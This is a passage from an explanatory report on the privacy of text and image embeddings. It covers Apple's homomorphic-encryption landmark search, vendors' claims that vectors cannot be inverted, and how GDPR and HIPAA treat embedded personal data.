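6. The server computes the similarity between the encrypted embedding and the landmarks in the shard. It returns encrypted scores along with data such as the landmarks' names.
7. The device decrypts the scores. A small model picks the best candidate, using the scores, the landmarks' popularity and location data stored on the device. The device then labels the photo.

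Apple also uses this type of encryption for exact lookups, such as identifying a caller. The method, called private information retrieval, lets a server return an entry without learning which one the device requested.

### A dot product on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so that decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the originals. As an invented example, suppose the phone's embedding is (3, 2) and a landmark's is (4, 5). Their dot product is

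3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22.

The phone chooses a secret key, s = 57. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random number a and a tiny random error e, then computes

b = a × s + 100 × m + e

and keeps only the last four digits of b. It sends a and b to the server but keeps s and e to itself.

| Number m | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1234 | 2 | 0640 |
| 2 | 4071 | −1 | 2246 |

The server multiplies the first row's a and b by 4 and the second row's by 5, then adds the results and again keeps four digits:

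a: 4 × 1234 + 5 × 4071 = 25,291 → 5291

b: 4 × 640 + 5 × 2246 = 13,790 → 3790

The phone receives 5291 and 3790 and removes the key:

3790 − 5291 × 57 = −297,797

Adding 300,000 gives 2203, which is back in the four-digit range. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 22, the right answer, although the server never had the 3 or the 2.

The leftover 3 in 2203 is the accumulated error. Without errors, someone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve for the key with simple algebra. But each operation can enlarge the error, and if it reached 50, the phone would round to the wrong answer.

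Anyone could break this example by trying all 10,000 keys. Apple uses a scheme called BFV, which replaces the single numbers with long polynomials, and chooses settings that give 128-bit security against ordinary and quantum computers. In the version that Asi and colleagues tested, one encrypted message holds 4,096 numbers, so the server can compute thousands of scores at once.

### What the choice of shard reveals

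The server has to know the shard's number to search the right part of the index. A shard contains landmarks with similar embeddings, so a request for it gives a hint about the photo. Apple acknowledges that this could reveal sensitive information.

Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, measured how much a similar system leaks. Their server cannot read the query or the scores, but it can see which clusters each query opens. Clusters often opened by the same query tend to be neighbours. From these patterns alone, an observer could recover 72% of the links between neighbouring clusters. Random decoys did not solve the problem, because an observer could compare repeats of a query and keep only the clusters that appeared every time. Using the same decoys each time cut the leak to about 2%. *Privacy-Preserving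 Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with trusted hardware, leaves such attacks to future work.

Apple's approach is to stop the server from linking queries to one another or to a device. Each layer hides something different:

| Layer | What it hides from Apple's servers | What could happen without it |
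|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The embedding and the scores | Apple could invert the embedding or compare it with any other images |
| Decoy queries | Whether a particular device really asked about a shard | A request for an unusual shard could point to the one person likely to make it |
| Relay | The device's network address | Apple could group a device's requests and pick out the shards that keep recurring |

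The relay can see the device's address but cannot read the request, which the device has encrypted for Apple. This protection depends on Apple and the relay's operator not pooling their records. If they did, Apple still couldn't read the embeddings, but it could see which shards each device queried, obscured only by a few decoys.

The server needs extra encryption keys to rearrange the encrypted numbers, and it could also recognise a device that reused them. In Wally, each query therefore carries fresh keys, which make up most of the request.

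### How much protection the decoys give

In Wally, each device sends a random number of decoy queries and spreads its queries over a period called an epoch. The server can count the requests to each shard, but the counts mix real and decoy queries from many devices. The differential privacy guarantee applies to these counts. Unlike noise added to an embedding, decoys don't make the search less accurate, because the device discards their results.

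Apple reports ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.000001 for each user's photo library. Ignoring δ, one library can make any set of counts at most e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as likely. If someone at Apple thought there was a 10% chance that a user had photographed landmarks in a certain shard, the counts could raise that estimate to at most about 20%.

The guarantee weakens as a device takes part in more epochs. Under the simplest accounting, which Asi and colleagues use, ε grows in proportion to the number of epochs. They set ε to 0.1 per epoch in their tests, so eight epochs would bring the total to 0.8. Apple's article does not state how many photos or how much time its figure covers.

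The guarantee also depends on other people's devices sending their share of decoys. If 10% of devices sent none, the rest would need to send 11% more to compensate.

### What encrypted search costs

Asi and colleagues tested Wally on 3.2 million web documents, assuming 500,000 users per epoch. They compared it with Tiptoe and Pacmann, which both hide the cluster completely. Tiptoe processes the whole database for every query, and Pacmann has each device download the database in advance and keep a summary of it. The search score is 1 if the right document always comes first.

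| System | Data sent and received per query | Queries per second on 10,000 processor cores | Search score (MRR@100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wally, one cluster | 0.56 MB | 25,974 | 0.12 |
| Wally, five clusters | 2.6 MB | 6,667 | 0.18 |
| Tiptoe | 17.4 MB | 909 | 0.11 |
| Pacmann | 61.6 MB | 34,482 | 0.26 |

The Tiptoe figures are the researchers' estimates, and Pacmann's come from its developers. Pacmann searches best, but each device has to store 614 MB. The embeddings in this test had 192 numbers, so an unencrypted query at 8 bits per number would take 192 bytes, and Wally's smallest query is about 2,900 times that size. Wally's users also wait up to two minutes for the epoch to end, which matters little if a phone labels photos in the background. Apple has not published comparable figures for its landmark index.

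The overhead may be somewhat higher than the table shows. Asi and colleagues estimate fewer than two decoys per user with 256 clusters, but their formula gives about 3.3 at the privacy level they state.

### The dispute over the default setting

In late December 2024, the software developer Jeff Johnson noticed that Enhanced Visual Search was on by default on his iPhone, and Android Authority and other outlets reported his complaint. Apple's description of the setting, quoted in 9to5Mac's *How Enhanced Visual Search on iPhone upgrades the Photos app*, mentioned privately matching places with an index maintained by Apple, but not that the phone would send anything.

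Another developer, Michael Tsai, collected the reactions in *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (2025). Johnson argued that privacy includes ownership as well as secrecy, so Apple needed his permission however well it protected the data. Tsai added that users could not effectively opt out if their devices sent data about their photos before they had used the search. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that he would have liked to study the design for leaks first, but by the time he learned of the feature, it was already active on his phone and he had just taken about 400 photos of recognisable places. The writer Nick Heer thought Apple had built the feature responsibly in nearly every way, but found it hard to trust because Apple had explained it poorly.

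Johnson's objection about consent would stand even if the encryption were perfect, and asking for permission would not reduce what the system leaks. None of the critics Tsai quotes showed that Apple could read the contents of a photo. Their technical worries concerned bugs, side channels and what the network traffic reveals. One pointed out that someone watching a user's connection could tell from a request that the user had taken a photo. Wally's guarantee covers only what the server sees, so it does not rule this out.

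Some critics also feared that a government could order Apple to add other images to the landmark index and have phones report any matches. Encryption would not prevent this, because Apple controls both the index and the software that decrypts the results. Apple has published its encryption library, so outsiders can check it, but has not published the code of the Photos app.

Johnson had found only a legal notice and the technical article on Apple's website. Apple had published a plain-language explanation by 24 February 2025, when Apple World Today's *How to turn off Enhanced Visual Search for Photos in iOS, iPadOS* (2025) quoted from it. Apple states in *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* that it does not store requests after returning the results and cannot link them to a user's account. If so, opting out later leaves nothing to delete, which partly answers a concern that Becker reported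 in *No opt-in* for the German technology site heise, but not the objection about consent. Apple's *Photos & Privacy*, dated 12 December 2025, still describes the feature as one users can turn off. Apple's researchers presented the system at the company's 2026 workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning.

### Shadow queries: cheaper, but without a guarantee

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to protect the stored documents rather than the query, without encryption. For each document, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer. The database stores the questions' embeddings, called shadow queries, in random order instead of the document's own embedding. A separate list records which question belongs to which document. When a user's query matches one of the questions, the system returns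 the corresponding document.

Feng and colleagues tested this on ten collections, with documents cut to 32 tokens. They attacked the stored vectors with vec2text and scored the results by the single words they shared with the document, where 100 is identical. The average score was 91 with no protection, 40 with noise of 0.01 and 27 with shadow queries. An attacker who knew about the defence raised the average to 34 by gathering similar vectors, recovering the questions and asking a language model to piece the document together. Search quality mostly stayed close to normal but fell noticeably on two collections.

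These scores make the protection look stronger than it is. The questions themselves score about 28 when compared directly with their documents, so an attack that scores 27 may have recovered nearly every question. The questions also reveal a lot, since each document's ten questions together contained between 48% and 80% of its tokens on average. One example question in the paper is about the role of a particular protein in a type of blood cancer. A similar question about a patient's record could reveal the diagnosis.

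Feng and colleagues' method requires ten vectors per document and one run of a language model over the collection, which takes far less computation than processing encrypted data for every search. But it has no formal guarantee, and the database's host receives each user's query as an ordinary embedding, which it could try to invert. Apple's system protects the query and does not need to hide its index, which is a list of landmarks.

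### Why encrypted search does not extend to language models

Search suits homomorphic encryption because the server multiplies each encrypted number only once, by a number it can read. Asi and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds for multiplying an encrypted message by known numbers and 2.5 milliseconds for multiplying two encrypted messages. The second operation also adds more error, and Wally's settings allow only about two in a row.

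A language model needs many more multiplications. Attention multiplies numbers that both come from the prompt, so both are encrypted. The non-linear functions in each layer are not simple sums and products, so the server has to approximate them with long chains of multiplications. In Isozaki and colleagues' system, the calculation is 4 multiplications deep when the server only returns scores, and 11 deep when it also checks, under encryption, whether a score passes a threshold. A language model has several steps like this check in each of its dozens of layers, so the server would have to stop repeatedly to reduce the accumulated error, which is slow.

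Apple avoids the problem by having the phone do the non-linear step, which is picking the best match. With a language model, the phone would have to decrypt and process intermediate results in every layer, for every token. Secure multiparty computation divides this work similarly, and the systems described earlier take tens of seconds to many minutes per token.

A server running a language model also can't save work by searching only one shard, as Apple's does, because a standard language model uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but a server that skipped the rest would learn which ones were used for the prompt, much as Apple's server learns which shard to search.

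## Product claims and the legal test for anonymous data

Apple encrypts its photo embeddings because its researchers assume that a server could invert them. Many other companies store embeddings that their own servers can read. Some tell customers that nobody can recover the original from a vector, and others warn that an attacker might. Which statement is right depends on the encoder, the length of the text and what the company stores alongside the vectors. The legal test is instead whether the vectors still count as data about a particular person.

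### Coding tools that index source code

Some programming tools embed a customer's whole codebase so that a search can find the relevant parts by meaning. CloudBees' undated *Data privacy and protection* covers Smart Tests, which picks the tests to run after a code change. JetBrains' *Getting started with Air Context* (20 October 2026) covers a search service for AI coding agents. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the security page of Cursor, an AI code editor, on 11 May 2025. All three companies say they do not keep the code itself, but their servers receive it first.

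| Tool | Who receives the code as text | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| CloudBees Smart Tests | CloudBees, then OpenAI | Vectors, commit details, test results |
| JetBrains Air Context | JetBrains | Vectors, file paths, the position of each chunk, repository identifiers |
| Cursor, in privacy mode | Cursor | Vectors, disguised file paths, line ranges, hashes of chunks |

CloudBees makes the strongest claim, that code "cannot be recovered from a stored vector in any practical sense". It says it uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the encoder that leaked the most in tests by Elaasar and Lopes. Their attack rebuilt 9.8% of code snippets of 60 to 80 characters exactly, so the claim is false for very short files. The evidence is inconclusive for files of ordinary length, because CloudBees describes one vector per file and none of the published attacks described earlier recovers long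 passages word for word. Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating their low scores on code as a general guarantee of privacy.

CloudBees also argues that the encoder loses information, which is true for long files. A vector of 1,536 numbers at 32 bits each holds 49,152 bits, or about 3,300 tokens at 15 bits per token. That is roughly 330 lines of code at ten tokens per line. But the vector of a longer file can still hold the file's purpose and some of its distinctive names.

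Candidate matching works on files of any length. Anyone with an OpenAI account can use the same encoder, so a thief could embed every release of a popular open-source library and look for identical vectors in the stolen database. A match with a release that has a known security hole would show that the customer uses that version. This attack assumes that CloudBees embeds whole, unaltered files.

CloudBees adds that embeddings do not allow it to inspect the code's behaviour "in any way", but its own description of the product contradicts this. The vectors place code that does similar things close together, and Smart Tests uses that closeness to predict which tests a change will affect. CloudBees also compares an embedding to a fingerprint, arguing that a fingerprint does not contain the person it came from, but fingerprints do identify people.

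JetBrains writes that Air Context "preserves code privacy" by storing vectors instead of source code. This is true only in the narrow sense that it limits what someone who breaks in later would find. The customer still has to trust JetBrains with the code, because the server receives it in chunks and computes the vectors. An intruder would also get the file paths, and a path such as payments/fraud_rules.py (an invented example) is readable without decoding. JetBrains does not name its encoder, so an intruder would have to identify it or translate the vectors before decoding them. JetBrains also deletes an index 14 days after the last search, which leaves less to steal.

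Cursor's statement was more careful. It acknowledged that attackers can reverse embeddings "in some cases" but considered this "somewhat difficult" against its own database, because the known attacks needed access to the encoder and worked on short texts. The point about length still holds, but ALGEN and vec2vec have since weakened the point about access. Vec2vec needs at least 50,000 stolen vectors, which a large codebase can supply. Augment Code, a rival company, wrote in *A real-time index for your codebase* (2025) that the embeddings of a large codebase can easily take up 10 gigabytes. That would be about 1.6 million vectors of 1,536 numbers. The translation attacks described earlier worked on ordinary text, and it is unclear how well they would work on code.

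Cursor also told users that an intruder in its vector database could definitely learn things about their code. Its shorter *Privacy & Security* page omits that warning and says the database holds embeddings and metadata but "none of your code". That statement is literally true. Stribling's *Securely indexing large codebases* explains that Cursor uploads every file of a codebase it has not seen before.

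Cursor caches each vector under a hash of the chunk it came from, which creates a separate risk. If these are ordinary hashes, a thief could split public code into chunks in the same way, hash them and look for matches, without needing the encoder. Keyed hashes, which need a secret to compute, would prevent this, but it is unclear from Willison's quotation which kind Cursor uses.

Augment Code warned in January 2025 that attackers can reverse-engineer embeddings into source code. That claim went further than the paper it cited, in which Song and Raghunathan recovered unordered words from ordinary sentences, not code. Augment runs its own embedding search instead of sending vectors to another company, so fewer parties receive the vectors, but the vectors reveal just as much.

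### Vector databases and search services

In *"Embeddings Aren't Human Readable" And Other Nonsense*, Walsh recalls senior leaders at vector database companies telling him that embeddings were like hashes. The article appears on the website of IronCore Labs, which sells encryption for vectors and so has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risk. Database providers' published statements vary from not mentioning inversion to openly warning about it.

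Pinecone's *Aligning GenAI use cases and User privacy concerns*, an undated guide from a vector database provider, recommends encrypting the metadata that customers store beside each vector, such as a name or account number. Pinecone writes that this leaves the database with "zero knowledge of the sensitive data", but that is false if the customer embeds short texts with a well-known encoder, because the vectors can still reveal the text. In the guide's example, a database of restaurant orders, encrypting the customer's name in the metadata would not protect it if the name also appeared in the text of the order.

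Meilisearch's *Data Privacy with Vectors & Embedders* (16 October 2025) tells customers that they can compute embeddings themselves and upload the results, in which case "no raw text ever leaves your systems". This is true of the embedding step, since no outside encoder receives the text. But Meilisearch is a document search service that keeps vectors for as long as "their documents exist", and a customer who uploads the documents to its cloud has sent the text anyway. A customer who uploads only vectors is still exposed to the vec2text attack if the texts are short and someone can identify the encoder.

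Zilliz's *Safeguarding Data*, also undated, warns that unauthorised access to vectors "could lead to data reconstruction attacks". The evidence supports this warning. Zilliz recommends access controls and encryption, which protect the vectors from thieves but don't hide them from a server that has to search them.

### Treating the vector like the document

Hussain (2026) gives the fullest warning of the group in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, writing that embeddings deserve "the same care as the raw text they encode". Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, therefore gives each customer's workspace its own storage, deletes vectors on the same schedule as the documents, and logs who reads them. It keeps embeddings computed for a single query only as long as the request lasts.

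Hussain overstates one part of the threat by writing that Jha and colleagues showed how to reverse "any embedding model". Their attack often failed between unrelated encoders, and it mostly recovered topics rather than wording. The recommendation doesn't depend on this claim, because vec2text justifies it for short passages from a known encoder.

Hussain also explains why Harvey rejected several technical defences. Hussain considers adding noise, projecting vectors at random and compressing them fragile because they either rest on wrong assumptions about the attacker or damage search. The attack that removed noise before decoding supports this. Hussain's argument against encryption, that business search must eventually compare unencrypted vectors, is less convincing because Apple's server compares encrypted ones, though with far more data per query.

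OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, made similar recommendations in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The list has an entry called "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which includes inversion. *Security for Legal SaaS* groups such threats into inversion, leaks between customers and gaps in access control. OWASP asks developers for four kinds of measure:

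- Access controls within the vector store, with separate partitions for different groups of users.
- Checks on where documents come from, so that nobody can plant false or malicious ones.
- A review whenever a company combines data from different sources, with labels that control who may see what.
- Detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter afterwards.

None of these measures makes a vector reveal less. They limit who obtains it and help the company notice a theft.

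### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained the boundary in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, still a draft for consultation. Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if it does but no one can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used.

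A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. According to the EDPB, an advertising company that recognises the same browser on several websites has identified its user, even if it never learns who that is.

For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is illegal. The EDPB gives little weight to illegality where the people involved would ignore the law, so its list of possible attackers includes criminals, rogue employees and foreign intelligence agencies. A contractual ban does not count as a legal ban, though it can support technical measures. The assessment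 must also allow for foreseeable technology, so data can become personal again as attacks improve.

The EDPB offers three criteria. Data that meet all of them are safely anonymous, while failing one calls for further analysis. Applied to a database with one vector per patient, they work out as follows:

- No Record Isolation means that no combination of values belongs to only one person. A vector database will almost always fail, because different texts practically never produce the same vector.
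- No Linkage means that nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere. The brain-scan embeddings failed a test of this kind, since the closest vector usually came from the same patient.
- No Inference means that nobody can draw a conclusion about a specific person that depends on that person's own data.

The EDPB suggests testing whether a database allows inference about a person by removing that person's record and repeating the attack. In the earlier example, an attacker found Anna Keller's diagnosis because one candidate sentence had a vector identical to one in the clinic's database. Without her record there would be no match, so the attacker learned the diagnosis from her data. The attacker could still guess that a woman of her age probably has high blood pressure, but that guess comes from knowledge of the population and does not make the database personal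 data.

### EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice decided in September 2025 how the test works when one organisation sends coded data to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, it replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which its privacy notice had not named as a recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people.

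The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023. In CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back. Its judgment settled three points:

- The comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal for everyone in all circumstances. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the answer depends, among other things, on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned.
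- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects them. The comments were personal data for the SRB, so it had to name Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* notes that this regulation closely follows the GDPR, so lawyers treat the judgment as a precedent for both.

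The SRB's random codes contain nothing about the names they replaced, so nobody can recover a name from its code without the SRB's list. An encoder, however, computes an embedding from the text, including any name in it, so the recipient may be able to recover the name from the vector alone.

### A hospital and its model provider

For example, a hospital might want a model provider to search its patient notes by meaning. The hospital sends embeddings, and the provider also runs the encoder that produced them. The analysis below is inferred from the judgment and the EDPB's draft, and is not a ruling by a court or regulator.

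For the hospital, the embeddings are personal data because it holds the original notes and can tell which vector belongs to which patient. It therefore needs a legal basis for sending them, plus one of the GDPR's special grounds for using health data. Under the SRB judgment, it must also name the provider, or at least the type of recipient, in its privacy notice.

For the provider, the answer depends on what it receives and whose purposes it serves.

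| Arrangement | Status for the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends text and the provider computes the vectors | Personal | The provider has received the notes themselves |
| The hospital computes the vectors and the provider searches them on its instructions | Personal | The EDPB judges a processor from the hospital's position |
| The provider uses vectors of short notes with names for its own research | Almost certainly personal | It has the encoder and could recover the names |
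| The provider uses vectors for its own research, and the hospital had removed names and other identifying details first | Depends on the case | The remaining details may or may not single someone out |

The second row depends on the concept of a processor, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf. The EDPB argues that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. This interpretation is still a draft and could change. If it stands, a provider that works only on a hospital's instructions can't avoid its duties by showing that it can't invert the vectors.

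In the third row, the provider decides the purpose, so its own ability to identify people matters. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a research institute receives excerpts from patient records and works independently of the hospital. If the institute has no means to identify anyone, the data it holds could be anonymous. The provider in the third row has the encoder, so it could train vec2text, which recovered 89% of full names from short hospital notes. A contract forbidding this would help, but under the draft it cannot replace a technical barrier.

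The fourth row is the hardest. Suppose a note reads "beekeeper, 67, stung 40 times, admitted after his hives fell on him". A reconstruction that got the number of stings wrong would still identify the man if the local newspaper had covered the accident. A note reading "patient reports mild headache" would probably identify nobody, even if the provider recovered every word. The provider therefore needs to examine the texts as well as the vectors.

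Under the draft, the vectors are also personal data for the provider if it is reasonably likely to pass them on to a recipient that might have the means to identify patients. The risk of theft also counts. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares coded data but keeps the key on outdated servers. Hackers could probably get both the data and the key, so the data are not anonymous to them.

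### Guidance and proposals that may change

*The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) reports that the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation on 16 January 2025 and took comments until 28 February. The draft treated pseudonymised data as personal even if somebody else held the information needed to identify people. Seven months later, the SRB judgment held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances.

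The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation follow the judgment. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, as a result, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Once final, the guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

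In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amended definition of personal data would state that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, and that it does not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify them. The EDPB takes the opposite view in its draft where onward transfer is likely. Under the Commission's wording, a provider without the encoder could more easily treat a hospital's vectors as anonymous. The legal position of the hospital, or of a provider able to invert the vectors, would not change. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council agree on it.

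### The two US routes for health data

In the United States, HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The rule no longer applies once the holder has de-identified the information in one of two permitted ways.

Under the route called Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include:

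- names, phone numbers and email addresses
- all parts of dates except the year
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of some postcodes
- medical record, Social Security and account numbers
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

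Under Expert Determination, someone trained in statistical methods examines the data and documents the analysis. The expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a person is very small, whether from the data alone or in combination with other reasonably available information. This is close to the European test because it considers a particular recipient and what else that recipient can obtain, whereas Safe Harbor mostly relies on a fixed list of identifiers.

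If a hospital removes all 18 identifiers from a note before embedding it, the vector cannot contain them. A hospital that embeds the original note and calls the vector de-identified because people can't read it has met neither condition, since nobody has removed the identifiers or assessed the risk.

Deleting only the names is not enough for Safe Harbor either. Without the name, the invented note "Anna Keller, record 44713, admitted 3 March 2026, bipolar disorder" still contains the record number and exact date, and an attacker might recover both from the vector. Removing them as well leaves "admitted 2026, bipolar disorder", which describes thousands of people. A decoder could still invent a name, and a reader could then attach the diagnosis to the wrong person.

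HIPAA also allows a hospital to label de-identified records with a code so it can find the patient again, but the hospital may not derive that code from information about the patient. This rules out a hashed Social Security number and, by the same reasoning, would rule out an embedding of the patient's record.

Safe Harbor is harder to apply to embeddings of images and recordings. A face template is plausibly a biometric identifier, which is on Safe Harbor's list. Heart recordings and brain scans are not on the list by name, although researchers have matched both to individuals. Expert Determination suits such data better because the expert can run the matching attack and measure how often it succeeds among as many people as the recipient could realistically search.

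### Does being hard to read count?

Embeddings reduce casual exposure. An administrator who scrolls through a table of vectors learns nothing about the patients, and a keyword search for a name finds nothing. Someone who receives the file by mistake would probably delete it. Recovering the texts from the vectors takes skill, a suitable attack and a motive, so the risk depends on who receives them.

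The wording of the GDPR supports much of this argument. Whether data is personal depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, taking account of cost, time and available technology, so a purely theoretical attack does not make data personal. Vectors that a private encoder produces from long, impersonal notes might well be anonymous for a recipient with no other information about the patients.

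The argument gives motive too much weight. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because it is hard to prove and can change. People can also identify someone by accident, or because outside circumstances force them to. The value of the information is what counts, if it would make up for the cost and effort of obtaining it. A list of patients with a stigmatised disease could be worth a lot to a blackmailer.

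The cost of an attack depends heavily on the text. Having to train a new vec2text model would deter a casual snooper, but anyone can download the models that Morris and colleagues published, and candidate matching costs a fraction of a cent per person. A company cannot base its assessment on the most expensive attack if a cheaper one would work.

A low average success rate for attacks also doesn't show that a dataset is anonymous. The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Vec2text recovered 8% of texts exactly when tested on passages of about 81 tokens. At that rate, an attack would expose about 8,000 texts in a database of 100,000. If even some of those named a patient, the whole database would count as personal data unless the company could handle those records separately.

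The GDPR names pseudonymisation and encryption as security measures, so a company that stores vectors instead of notes can still cite this as one safeguard among others. Under the GDPR, a company need not tell the people affected by a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorised access, as encryption does. A clinic that lost properly encrypted vectors, with the key still safe, could use that exception. If it lost ordinary embeddings of short notes that contained names, then to use the exception it would have to explain why an attacker could not run vec2text on them.
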